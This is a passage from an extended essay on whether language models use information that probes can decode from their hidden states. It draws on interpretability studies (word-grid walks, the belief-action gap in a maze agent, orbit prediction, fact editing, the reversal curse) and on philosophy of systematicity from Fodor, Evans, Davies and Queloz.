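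This is strong evidence that the network used its board to choose moves, but other interventions can be harder to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role. If changing a state changes the output, the state is relevant, but several accounts of what it does may fit the same result. In their example from neuroscience, suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, yet if the region is permanently destroyed, the song soon recovers. The sudden silencing disrupted the song by disturbing other regions that the song depends on.

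A failed intervention is even harder to interpret. Yetman's worry about a second mechanism is justified, because later parts of a language model sometimes compensate for a disabled part. The edit may also have missed the directions that matter. Probes can also miss relevant directions. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf in which adding certain lists of numbers to the hidden states steered the model's answers. In 5 of 72 settings, this worked even though three decoders had failed to read the answer from those states.

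### A map made of words

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, studied a change of task directly. They call a representation **deployable** for a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context, and **inert** otherwise, even if a probe can decode it. The same representation can be deployable for one prompt and inert for another. It is **flexibly deployable** if it is deployable in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it.

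To rule out facts memorized in training, they made up a small world for each prompt. Imagine sixteen ordinary words placed at random on a grid:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | lamp | river | coat | bird |
| **Row 2** | stone | clock | salt | door |
| **Row 3** | cup | leaf | train | ring |
| **Row 4** | hat | moon | desk | fish |

The model never sees the grid. It sees only a random walk, a long list such as "lamp, river, clock, stone, cup, leaf", in which each word is next to the one before. Core Francisco Park and colleagues had shown in 2025 that as such a list grows, a model's hidden states for the words arrange themselves like the grid. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this for four open-weight models, three sizes of Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 13B, though in a few cases the arrangement decayed again later. One of their measures is the normalized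 Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ A(i, j) ‖h(i) − h(j)‖² ÷ Σ ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

where h(i) is the average hidden state for word i, both sums run over all pairs of words, and A(i, j) is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low value means that neighbouring words have similar hidden states.

In the first experiment, the model had to name a possible next word in the walk, and any neighbour of the last word counted as correct. In one condition, the walk was in the model's own unfinished reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message with an instruction to give the next word, so a few formatting tokens came between the walk and the answer. The models did well when continuing the walk but poorly after the instruction, even with longer walks. The hidden states matched the grid at least as well in the second condition, so a worse map doesn't explain the difference.

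In the second experiment, the models had a new task after the walk. The prompt gave examples of a rule, such as "two steps down", which takes "lamp" to "cup" and "river" to "leaf". The model then had to apply the rule to another word, so that "bird" should give "ring". Because the words are arbitrary, the model can work out the answer only by using the layout implied by the walk. On the 4-by-4 grid, the models got about 40% right for both one-step and two-step rules, and they did worse on most other layouts.

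Even 40% overstates how much the models used the map, because both rules allow shortcuts. For the one-step rule, a model that names a random neighbour from the walk is right about 30% of the time on a grid. For the two-step rule, the prompt's six examples use twelve of the sixteen words and the question uses a thirteenth, so a model that guesses among the remaining three is right a third of the time without knowing where any word is.

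To test whether the models could learn such a rule from examples, Lepori and colleagues described the grid in words, listing each item's coordinates, and gave the same examples. Some models now scored above 75% on the 4-by-4 grid. They also found that the hidden states of the words inside the examples matched the grid less well than the hidden states of the same words in the walk. The models seem not to have carried the map over from the walk to the examples, where they needed it.

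Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert. By their own definition this is a causal claim, but their main experiments measure answers and distances between hidden states without editing any states. There is some causal evidence for the easier task of continuing the walk. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave a model walks that mixed two competing layouts. Copying hidden states from late layers of one run into another transferred almost all of the model's preference for one layout. They think that the model infers the layout and also copies recent steps. If so, the model can use its map of the layout to continue the walk, but this leaves open whether it can use the map when the prompt asks for something else.

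### Reasoning models and worked examples

Reasoning models, which think in writing before they answer, could in principle describe the grid to themselves in words. Lepori and colleagues tried the rule task on four of the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when the prompt described the grid, so difficulty with the rule doesn't explain their errors.

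When asked what structure lay behind a walk, the Gemini models usually mentioned a grid of the right size. This was a lenient test, because they didn't have to say which word went where. Removing the written reasoning consistently lowered Pro's accuracy but sometimes raised Flash's. The models' hidden states are not public, so it is unclear whether the models had an accurate map and failed to use it or never had one. Their successors are considerably stronger and may not fail in the same way.

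The open-weight models could do much better with a different prompt. Matsutani and colleagues put up to 32 worked examples before the question, each with its own walk, rule examples and correct answer. The words were in different places each time, so a model couldn't copy an answer from an earlier grid. Accuracy rose for all three Qwen3 models they tested and on every layout, even when the examples used a differently shaped layout from the question.

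A probe could tell which words were neighbours about equally well with or without worked examples in the prompt, so the examples did not give the models a better map. They did change where the map lay in the hidden state, since probes trained with worked examples failed without them. Erasing the map also did more harm, relative to erasing random directions, when the prompt included worked examples, so the models were relying on the map more than they did without them.

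Matsutani and colleagues call this use partial and say that some of the improvement came from shortcuts such as ruling out candidates. But no parameter changed between the two conditions, so the inertness that Lepori and colleagues observed depends partly on the prompt. Lepori and colleagues had also tried adding solved examples, without success, but according to Matsutani and colleagues they used at most three and kept every word in the same place.

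Someone who holds the agent reading might compare the model to a student who knows a town well but doesn't understand an odd puzzle about it. If she does fine after seeing a few solved puzzles, we wouldn't say she had just learned the town. The comparison explains the model's failure after a plain instruction to name the next word less well, because that instruction isn't odd.

### The same gap in grammar and geometry

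Models also leave information unused in tasks more ordinary than made-up grids. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) uses sentences such as "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". Mary is supposed to leave in the first sentence and John in the second. A model that always picks the noun nearest to "leave" will get only the first one right.

The study compared the models' answers with those of a linear probe on 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German. The gap was largest for Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, a very small model, on questions about sentences of the "promised" kind. The model chose the right person 25.0% of the time, compared with 90.3% for the probe. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was systematically choosing the wrong person.

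The problem persisted in a larger model, Qwen3-14B Instruct, when it had to choose between paraphrases. The model was right on 95.8% of "told" sentences but only 58.3% of "promised" sentences, while the probe scored 100% on both. There were only 24 sentences of each kind, and the probe's score is its best over all layers, which inflates it. A gap of more than forty points is too large for these limitations alone to explain, but the exact figures are uncertain.

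Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, found an even wider gap in technical drawing. They gave eight models the numbers that define the lines and circles in a sketch and asked how two of them were related, with eight possible answers such as parallel or tangent. They scored the results by macro-F1, which averages performance over the eight answers. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.125. Linear probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725, and the models' own answers scored between 0.028 and 0.344.

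Some of the failure came from the models' general preference for certain answers and had little to do with geometry. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time, whatever the sketch. Correcting for each model's preference raised the scores to between 0.142 and 0.380. The same kind of correction helped the model that always said "yes" to logic problems, but here it closed only a small part of the gap.

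A good part of the probes' score didn't depend on anything the model had learned. The relations follow from the numbers in the prompt, and a standard statistical method trained on those numbers, without any language model, scored about 0.70. Probes on untrained networks scored roughly 0.5. Training did make the relations easier for a linear probe to read.

Neither study shows by intervention that the models ignore the decoded information. Liang and colleagues restored hidden states they had corrupted, and this repaired many predictions, but those were the probe's predictions, not the model's. When they pushed hidden states from one relation towards another, the model's answers rarely changed to match, and did so no more reliably than after random pushes.

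### Agents that walk into walls

The gap matters more when a model acts on what it has worked out. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three cases the model correctly reported, when asked, that a wall blocked a certain direction, but it chose that direction.

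Three cases are only an illustration, so the researchers also defined a general measure. They used probes to estimate where the model took itself to be, and its past choices to estimate a value g for each situation. For a chosen action a, the belief-action gap is

R = (highest expected g that any action would bring) − (expected g that a brings)

where the expectation is over the positions that the probes consider possible. A gap of zero means that the model chose the best action by its own lights, even if it was wrong about where it was.

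Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. Its actions fitted the decoded position better after reasoning, even though the position was harder to decode with probes. This suggests that reasoning did not help by giving the model a clearer picture of its position.

The measure depends heavily on g, what the model was trying to do, which the researchers had to infer from its behaviour. Their estimates predicted only 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent gap before reasoning may therefore come from a poor estimate of g.

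Okcu and colleagues then tried to control the model's choices. When they gave it reasoning taken from a different situation, it tended to choose the action that went with that reasoning. Editing hidden states was much less effective. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing the hidden states at the last twelve words or so of reasoning worked in 20.8% of cases at best. Okcu and colleagues rightly say that the model may still use the information, since these results show only that these particular edits don't control the action.

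### From orbits to forces

Another way to change the task is to train the model a little further on a new one and see what it makes of the examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with a network that predicts the paths of planets. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would go. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force between the sun and each planet,

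F = G m₁m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law covers much more than orbits. The researchers wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict positions would arrive at anything like it.

Researchers trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new ones were almost perfect. They then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on examples of the force acting on a planet. Its predicted forces were poor, though a few examples should have been enough if it had been tracking masses and distances all along. The researchers searched for the formula that best described these predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a planet's mass. A comparison model given the true masses and positions recovered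 Newton's law every time.

The same researchers ran a similar test on Othello. Different lists of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that represents the board should treat those lists alike when it learns a new task. The researchers created many small tasks in which each board had a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned networks on a few examples from each task. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, gave the same label to two lists of moves leading to the same board 70.3% of the time if they had first been trained on Othello, compared with 70.8% if they had not. The Othello training also made them more likely to treat different boards as the same.

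When the researchers trained a network to write out the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. Apparently the network had kept only as much of the board as it needed to predict moves. Kenneth Li and colleagues had shown earlier that their network used its board to choose moves, the task it was trained for, but Vafa and colleagues found that such networks don't rely on the board when they learn another task.

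The two results are compatible, partly because an edit tests what a trained network does, while fine-tuning tests what it can easily learn next. A network could represent the board well and still learn a new task without using that representation, so poor results after fine-tuning don't show that the representation is missing.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the orbit network. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens and started with no information that token 3,500 was close to token 3,501. Without an accurate representation of position, it was unlikely to work out distances, let alone forces. The team trained similar networks on plain numbers instead. A network given the last hundred positions encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. A network given only two positions encoded the ellipse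 less well, but a linear probe recovered the force from it with an R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect.

So a network of this type can encode Newton's force if its designers remove the information that Kepler's method needs. But the evidence comes from probes. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether either network could use what it encoded for a new task, so Vafa and colleagues' question remains open for the improved networks. The network with the longer context predicted orbits more accurately, which means Kepler's method worked better for the task the network was trained on.

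### Why would a model leave information unused?

One possible reason is that the information lies along a direction that the model's output doesn't depend on. A model chooses between two answers by comparing the hidden state with a fixed list of numbers for each, so only differences along one particular direction affect the choice, whereas a probe can use any direction. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes this mismatch in the language model Pythia-6.9B early in its training, when a probe could tell whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural but the model's output didn't yet reflect it. That study is about models still in training, but the worked examples on word grids seem to have had a related effect, since they moved the map to directions that the model could use.

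Information may also arrive too late. If the map of the grid forms in layer 30, the first 29 layers can't use it when they process the next word. Lepori and colleagues suspect something like this, and suggest that making the map available to earlier layers might help. Writing the map out in words does this indirectly, because the model then processes those words as input, starting from the first layer.

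A third possibility is that a simpler method worked well enough in training. The nearest noun usually names the one who leaves, and a rough representation of the board usually gives the right legal moves. Training rewards the output regardless of how the model reaches it. This would explain why the failures of Lu and colleagues' models cluster in sentences where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

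These explanations all depend on the model having information it could use. With the technical drawings, the prompt may instead have contained information from which a trained probe could compute the relations but the model could not.

### Does fine-tuning reveal knowledge or create it?

A model that fails a task but succeeds after a little further training may have known what it needed all along. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned three of their models on 400 pairs of lines and circles, each given with the correct relation. The models' own answers improved from at most 0.141 to between 0.637 and 0.699. Such an improvement from so few examples suggests that the models had a head start. The statistical method that worked from the raw numbers reached only 0.484 with the same examples, whereas linear probes on the original hidden states reached 0.611 to 0.627.

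These comparisons show that the original hidden states were useful for learning the task, but not that the models already knew the relations and merely lacked a way to express them. Liang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can change both the hidden states and how the model turns them into answers. Comparing the hidden states before and after fine-tuning would help separate these two effects. The word grids are easier to interpret because worked examples in the prompt don't change the parameters, although they also change the hidden states.

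It also matters whether the fine-tuning examples could have supplied what the model seems to have known. The relation between two lines can be calculated from the prompt, so 400 examples might have taught the models to calculate it, but a landmark's location can't be calculated. Suppose a model completes sentences about landmarks correctly but ignores their locations when it plans trips. Researchers fine-tune it on travel plans for 400 landmarks, and it then plans sensible trips to other landmarks. These new plans depend on cities that the fine-tuning examples never mentioned, so the model must have had those facts already and learned from fine-tuning to use them in planning.

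On the tool reading, that would be enough to show that the earlier model knew where the landmarks were, because it already had a record of their locations and fine-tuning made that record useful for a second task. Someone who holds the agent reading could accept these facts and still deny that the earlier model knew, since it did not use the locations when it planned trips.

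## Why might knowledge require systematic reasoning?

Anyone who holds the agent reading needs a reason to deny knowledge to a model that completes sentences with "Paris" but ignores the city when it plans a trip. Philosophers of mind have offered two. One is that nobody can think something without being able to think related things. The other is that understanding a claim includes seeing some of what follows from it. Both are better reasons than the fact that people are usually more consistent, which isn't enough because it might just be a fact about people.

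### From "John loves Mary" to "Mary loves John"

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that we never find people who can think that John loves Mary but can't think that Mary loves John. They called this property of thought systematicity. It concerns which thoughts people are able to have, whether or not they believe them. Most people believe that humans walk dogs and few believe that dogs walk humans, but anyone who can think the first can also think the second.

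Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined learning English from an enormous phrase book. Because each entry is independent of the others, a learner could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers can say both because they build sentences from parts that they can rearrange. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts have parts too, and that the mind works on them much as a conventional computer works on strings of symbols.

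Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar claim about inference. Anyone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store." A mind without structured thoughts might manage the inference with two names or four but not with three, or its success might depend on something irrelevant, such as when it learned the premises.

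They were criticizing connectionism, the view that networks of simple connected units are good models of the mind. In the networks they discussed, a single unit could stand for a whole statement without determining what the other units stood for. Someone could build such a network to be systematic, but could just as easily build one with gaps anywhere.

Fodor and Pylyshyn excused some failures as the result of limited memory and attention. For example, hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although it is grammatical. They gave this explanation partly because people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. A similar test might help to decide which of a language model's failures to excuse. If a model fails when it must answer at once but succeeds when it can write out its reasoning, it is more like a speaker with limited memory than a learner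 who has only memorized a phrase book.

### Evans's generality constraint

The philosopher Gareth Evans made a similar idea a condition on having a thought. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), he places the thought that a is F at the intersection of two series of thoughts, one about the same object with different properties (a is F, a is G, a is H) and one about different objects with the same property (a is F, b is F, c is F). Under his generality constraint, if we credit someone with the thought that a is F, she must have the conceptual resources to think that a is G, for every property G that she has a conception of. For example, if she can think that the Eiffel Tower is tall and knows what it is for something to be hollow, she must be able to think that the Eiffel Tower is hollow.

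In *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, Queloz supports this with an example adapted from Andy Clark. Somebody promises you a robot that can think, but all it can do is say "The cat is on the mat" when a cat is on a mat. You wouldn't conclude that it can think but has only one thought. Unless it can also think something like "The mat is on the cat", it is doubtful that it thinks anything about cats or mats.

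Fodor took systematicity to be an empirical fact. He allowed that a mind might grasp that Mary loves John but not that John loves Mary, although no such minds seem to exist. Evans's constraint concerns what it takes to have such a thought at all.

The two views therefore differ on what it means when a system answers one question but fails a closely related one. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, the failure would suggest that the system stores its answers separately, like the entries in a phrase book. For Evans, it could also cast doubt on the answer that the system got right. On his view, a system that can't entertain the false thought that Big Ben is in Paris doesn't think that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris either, whatever words it produces. How much doubt one failure should raise depends on how strong the constraint is. *The generality of particular thought* (Dickie, 2010) objects to two arguments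 for Evans's strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker version.

Neither view fully supports the agent reading, because both are about what a thinker is able to think, and a thinker can understand a question without knowing the answer. For example, a model might be unable to recall the name of the iron tower in Paris, yet handle every word of the question correctly elsewhere. Even the claim about inference requires only that a thinker treat similar inferences alike. If a model told visitors to the Colosseum to go to Rome but never drew the parallel conclusion about the Eiffel Tower, it would have the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought minds didn't have. But if it never drew such conclusions about any landmark, it would have no gap of this kind, because it would be equally bad with all of them.

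Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom argue that understanding a concept requires grasping some of what follows from applying it. Imagine a device that lights up whenever you point it at something that is F. You could use it to sort things into F and not F without any idea of what being F implies. On their view, you would have only a label for those things, not a concept. Understanding that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris would therefore include grasping some of the consequences, such as that it isn't in Rome.

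This supports the agent reading, but it depends on a disputed theory of concepts, one that Fodor rejected. He thought a concept gets its content from its relation to things in the world, and that a person can have the concept without grasping its connections to any others. So someone can accept his argument for systematicity and still deny that understanding a fact requires reasoning from it.

### The connectionist reply

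Many connectionists accepted that human thought is systematic but denied that this showed that thought consists of symbols. Nobody disputed that a network could be systematic in principle, because one can build a symbol-processing computer out of a network. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) describes the dilemma this creates for connectionists. If they can't explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate, but if they explain it by building a symbol system out of a network, they have not offered an alternative to symbols.

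Evans held that thoughts are structured, but he did not infer that thinking involves manipulating symbols. In his view, the thoughts that John is happy and that Harry is happy share a structure because both use the thinker's ability to think of someone as happy. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (Queloz, 2025) suggests that systematic patterns could emerge from the way people acquire and practise such abilities, so we don't need an inner language to explain them. A network that reused the same abilities across many sentences could be systematic for the same reason.

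Connectionists can also question the standard of explanation. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin later required a theory to explain systematicity as a matter of natural law rather than an accident of how someone set up the system. Symbol-processing theories probably can't meet this standard either, since a programmer can write a symbol-processing program that handles "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John".

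Queloz also points to practical progress, citing a 2023 result by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who trained a network over many learning episodes so that it became better at learning to recombine what it had learned. Paul Smolensky, a prominent connectionist, called this a breakthrough in training networks to be systematic. Queloz concludes that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge has lost much of its force.

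Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that training one network to be systematic doesn't explain why all human minds are systematic. That is a fair point about psychology, but it matters less when we ask what a particular language model knows, because then we are asking whether that model has gaps, however it came to have or avoid them.

### Davies's middle notion

A model that passes every test might still have memorized each answer separately. In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies described tacit knowledge, which depends on what causes a system's behaviour. It lies between two more familiar notions, explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule or fact if it contains a statement of it and consults that statement, as a program might look up "Paris is the capital of France" in a database. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule,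 whatever the cause.

Behaviour can fit several rules equally well, so fitting a rule isn't enough to show that a system knows it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, which applies Davies's account to language models, imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its behaviour might fit a rule about pointy and floppy ears as well as it fits a rule about the shape of the pupils. W. V. Quine had raised this problem for Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers have tacit knowledge of grammar. Several sets of rules could describe what speakers do, and speakers can't state any of them, so Quine asked what makes one set the one they follow. Davies answers that the right rules match the causal structure inside the speaker.

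He set three conditions for tacit knowledge. Budding explains them with a toy network that reads sentences about tourist attractions and outputs either "Paris" or "Berlin".

- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings. Sentences about landmarks and names of cities do.
- **Causal systematicity.** The processing must follow the pattern of meanings. For example, one common cause should produce the answers to all sentences about where the Eiffel Tower is, and another should do the same for the Brandenburg Gate.
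- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs that share a meaning must also share a physical property that sends them to the common cause. (Davies's use of "syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar.) One unit might become active whenever a sentence is about the Eiffel Tower.

A lookup table could give the same answers without meeting the second condition, because it stores a separate answer for each sentence. A researcher can distinguish the table from the network by intervening on each. Suppose she changes the network's common cause for the Eiffel Tower so that it leads to "Berlin", and changes the lookup table's answer to the first sentence below.

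| Sentence to complete | Before either change | Network after the change | Lookup table after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is located in… | Paris | Berlin | Berlin |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to… | Paris | Berlin | Paris |
| The Eiffel Tower is the main attraction in… | Paris | Berlin | Paris |
| The Sacré-Cœur is in the city of… | Paris | Paris | Paris |

Before the changes, the two systems gave the same answers. Afterwards, the network gives a new answer to every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, while the table gives a new answer to only one. If the network had also placed the Sacré-Cœur in Berlin (last row), the researcher would have changed something that the network uses for Paris landmarks in general.

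Davies's condition applies relative to a pattern. A system's statements of the tower's location might all have a common cause, while the system uses an unrelated process to plan trips. It would then be causally systematic with respect to the pattern in its statements, but not with respect to a wider pattern that also includes its trip planning.

### How similar is similar enough?

Davies himself denied that networks of the usual kind have tacit knowledge, because he thought they fail the third condition. They represent each item by a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern shifts with context, so the one for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from the one in "a cup of coffee". If no single property is common to all sentences about coffee, nothing ensures that those sentences reach the same cause, and so the second condition fails too. Awkwardly, this puts a network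 that copes well with new sentences in the same category as a lookup table, which can't cope with them at all.

Budding keeps the first two conditions and weakens the third. She argues that inputs with similar meanings don't need to share an identical property as long as the model represents them by similar lists of numbers, which should lead to similar processing. She accepts that it is hard to confirm that the processing is the same, and relies on indirect evidence from interventions.

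Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to an earlier appeal to similarity. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The argument works because "slower than" means the same thing each time. If it stood for three merely similar relations, the conclusion might not follow. Likewise, a model's hidden states for the Eiffel Tower and Blackpool Tower might be close together, but the model shouldn't treat the two as the same place.

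But Budding may concede more to Davies than she has to. She describes the first layer of a language model as already reflecting a word's context, though context enters only through attention, which in GPT-type models takes it only from earlier words. Every sentence that begins with "The Eiffel Tower" therefore produces exactly the same hidden states at "Tower", whatever comes next. These sentences share an identical property of the kind Davies wanted. Budding's weaker condition is needed for sentences that mention the tower later or by another name.

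### What an edited fact shows

Budding's main evidence for causal systematicity comes from Meng and colleagues' work on GPT-J. They used causal tracing, in which they corrupted a subject's name and then restored one hidden state at a time. The results pointed to the small networks in the middle layers, which they treat as lookup tables. The key for a subject and the value that the network returns for it are both lists of numbers.

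To edit a fact, Meng and colleagues change the table of parameters, W, that converts keys into values. Let k be the key for the Eiffel Tower, so that Wk is its present value, and let v* be a new value that leads the model to answer "Rome". The simplest change that produces v* is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk)

where kᵀk is the key multiplied by itself, number by number, and added up. Applying W′ to k gives v*, as intended. For any other key j, the result is

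W′j = Wj + (v* − Wk) × (kᵀj ÷ kᵀk)

The last factor measures how much j overlaps with k. It is 1 if the keys are the same, which changes the value completely, and 0 if they don't overlap, which changes nothing. If a key partly overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's, its value moves part of the way towards Rome. Meng and colleagues' formula includes a correction that protects the keys the model commonly uses, but the effect is still a matter of degree. So the similarity that Budding relies on can explain both why an edit affects other sentences about the tower and why it sometimes affects other landmarks.

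Meng and colleagues scored their edits for generalization and specificity, which Budding treats as two signs of a common cause. If one cause produces all the answers about the tower's city, changing it should change all of those answers and no others. Each edit targeted a single statement, yet the new answer usually appeared for paraphrases too (generalization), and most unrelated facts stayed as they were (specificity). Neither score was perfect, possibly because networks reuse the same units for unrelated purposes, so a change meant for one fact can disturb another. Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary.

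Peter Hase and others found a more serious difficulty in a 2023 replication. Edits at other locations worked about as well as edits at the locations causal tracing had identified, so a successful edit doesn't show that the original fact was stored at the edited spot. Similarly, a new road sign could send every driver to Rome without showing how drivers used to find their way to Paris.

When an edit spreads to paraphrases, the model must be processing them through some common point where one change affects them all. A lookup table of separate sentences has no such point, so the experiments are evidence against pure memorization of sentences. They are weaker evidence that a single stored record had been producing all the answers. Budding notes that a fact might be spread over several layers, with some layers duplicating the work of others.

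Whether this is systematic enough depends on which pattern we mean. Paraphrases share a meaning, so a common cause for them is what Davies asked for. But they are an easy case, especially when they begin with the same name and so produce the same key. A question that describes the tower without naming it may not produce that key. A further, harder test is whether an edit also changes the model's answers about facts that follow from the edited one.

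Even if GPT-J met Davies's conditions, it would not follow that the model had beliefs about the Eiffel Tower. Budding mentions an objection, due to Evans and Davies, that people use their tacit knowledge of grammar for little besides forming and understanding sentences, whereas they can use a belief for almost anything. A person can also have tacit knowledge of a rule without the concepts needed to state it, while knowing the capital of France seems to require a concept of France. Budding sets these objections aside because she wants tacit knowledge to explain what models do and doesn't claim that it amounts to anything stronger. Tacit knowledge in this sense fits the tool reading well. It requires the model to use a record reliably across a family of sentences, but the family can be small.

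### Making everything fit together

A traveller could meet both Fodor's and Evans's requirements while believing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and also that it is in Rome. Each belief has the right sort of parts, and she can recombine them as she likes, but the two beliefs contradict each other. Queloz calls the structure within a thought microsystematicity, and the way a whole set of thoughts fits together macrosystematicity. Macrosystematicity is an older ideal, which Immanuel Kant and other eighteenth-century philosophers regarded as a demand of reason.

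A set of claims can be more or less macrosystematic along five dimensions. It should be consistent, so that no claim contradicts another, and coherent, so that the claims support one another. It should also be comprehensive, with no obvious gaps, and principled, with particular claims derived from general ones. It should be parsimonious, with few principles. These aims can conflict. For example, covering every case may require extra principles.

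People often fall short of this ideal, so holding language models to it requires an argument. Queloz gives five reasons for wanting systematic thought and thinks each of them extends to AI.

| Reason | What systematic thought makes possible | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | Counting as thinking about the world at all | Consistency |
| Hermeneutic | Understanding a claim through its links to other claims | Coherence, and some general principles |
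| Epistemological | Deciding whether to accept a new claim | Consistency and coherence, with higher standards in science |
| Critical | Finding hidden conflicts and unfair decisions | General principles, consistently applied |
| Didactic | Explaining a subject so that people accept and remember it | As much order as the learner needs, with few principles |

The constitutive reason, that systematic reasoning is part of what it is to have beliefs, goes back to Kant and his contemporaries. Suppose someone sees a stick that looks straight in the air and bent in water, and is indifferent to the conflict. She isn't treating these as two appearances of one stick. Similarly, if a system asserts both that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that it is in Rome, and shows no tendency to resolve the contradiction, it is hard to say in what sense the system believes either.

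Queloz requires only that a system strive for consistency, not that it achieve it. He explains striving without reference to desires or consciousness, as a reliable disposition to produce claims that fit together and to detect and correct those that don't, whether by itself or after feedback. The agent reading can use this disposition to identify which lapses are oversights. If a model plans an afternoon at the Eiffel Tower and dinner an hour later in Rome, but revises the plan when the user asks how long the journey takes, we can treat the mistake as an oversight. Researchers would also need to object to some correct plans, because a model that gives those up just as readily is only agreeing with the user.

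The other four reasons have more to do with the people who use a model's output. A scientist who gets a bare hypothesis from a model may not understand it, or know whether to accept it, until she sees how it fits the data and the principles of her field. People affected by an official decision want to know that the same principles were applied to everyone. The didactic reason already applied around 1600, when Protestant theologians published orderly summaries of the new doctrines, which they called systems, because their followers were confused about what to believe. These are also good reasons to want an orderly textbook, and nobody thinks a textbook knows what is in it, so only the constitutive reason bears directly on whether a model knows anything.

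Queloz wrote in 2025 that language models had yet to meet the ideal of systematic reasoning, and that a model might contradict in one conversation what it had asserted in another. Training helps explain this, because people who rate a chatbot's replies tend to mark down those that contradict themselves. Training on these ratings indirectly rewards consistency within a reply, but gives much less incentive for consistency between conversations.

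Queloz thinks that how systematic a model should be depends on which model it is, which of the five purposes it serves, and for whom. A companion chatbot needs to maintain the impression of a single point of view, while one that supplies trivia can seem like a database without disappointing anyone. A model that derived everything it said from first principles would be useless for most conversations.

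This flexibility makes sense for deciding what to build but is harder to accept as an account of knowledge, because a model doesn't come to know more facts when its users ask less of it. Queloz applies the same reasoning even to the constitutive purpose, since he says the need for a model to seem like a thinker comes from us. A defender of the agent reading would reply that whether a model has a view of the world doesn't depend on whether anyone needs it to have one.

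She can still use Queloz's argument that a believer must care about contradictions, in his undemanding sense of tending to avoid and correct them. But this is a lower standard than using a fact wherever it matters. The argument also assumes that norms of coherence apply to language models, and many philosophers would first want evidence that these models have beliefs.

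## Do models draw the consequences of the facts they have learned?

Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also say who the first woman in space was. This is about as simple as an inference can be, and on the agent reading, a model that knows the fact should be able to make it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that language models often couldn't make inferences of this kind.

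### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* fine-tuned GPT-3 on short sentences about invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*, to control whether the name or the description came first. The name always came first for 30 facts, and the description for another 30. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, though never in the same document, so that the model could learn that such facts hold in both directions. Each fact had 30 wordings for each order in which it appeared. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly after fine-tuning.

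| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% figure is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. In the reverse direction, when given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set, so there was no sign of even partial learning. Larger models did no better, and neither did a small model trained on 40,000 sentences.

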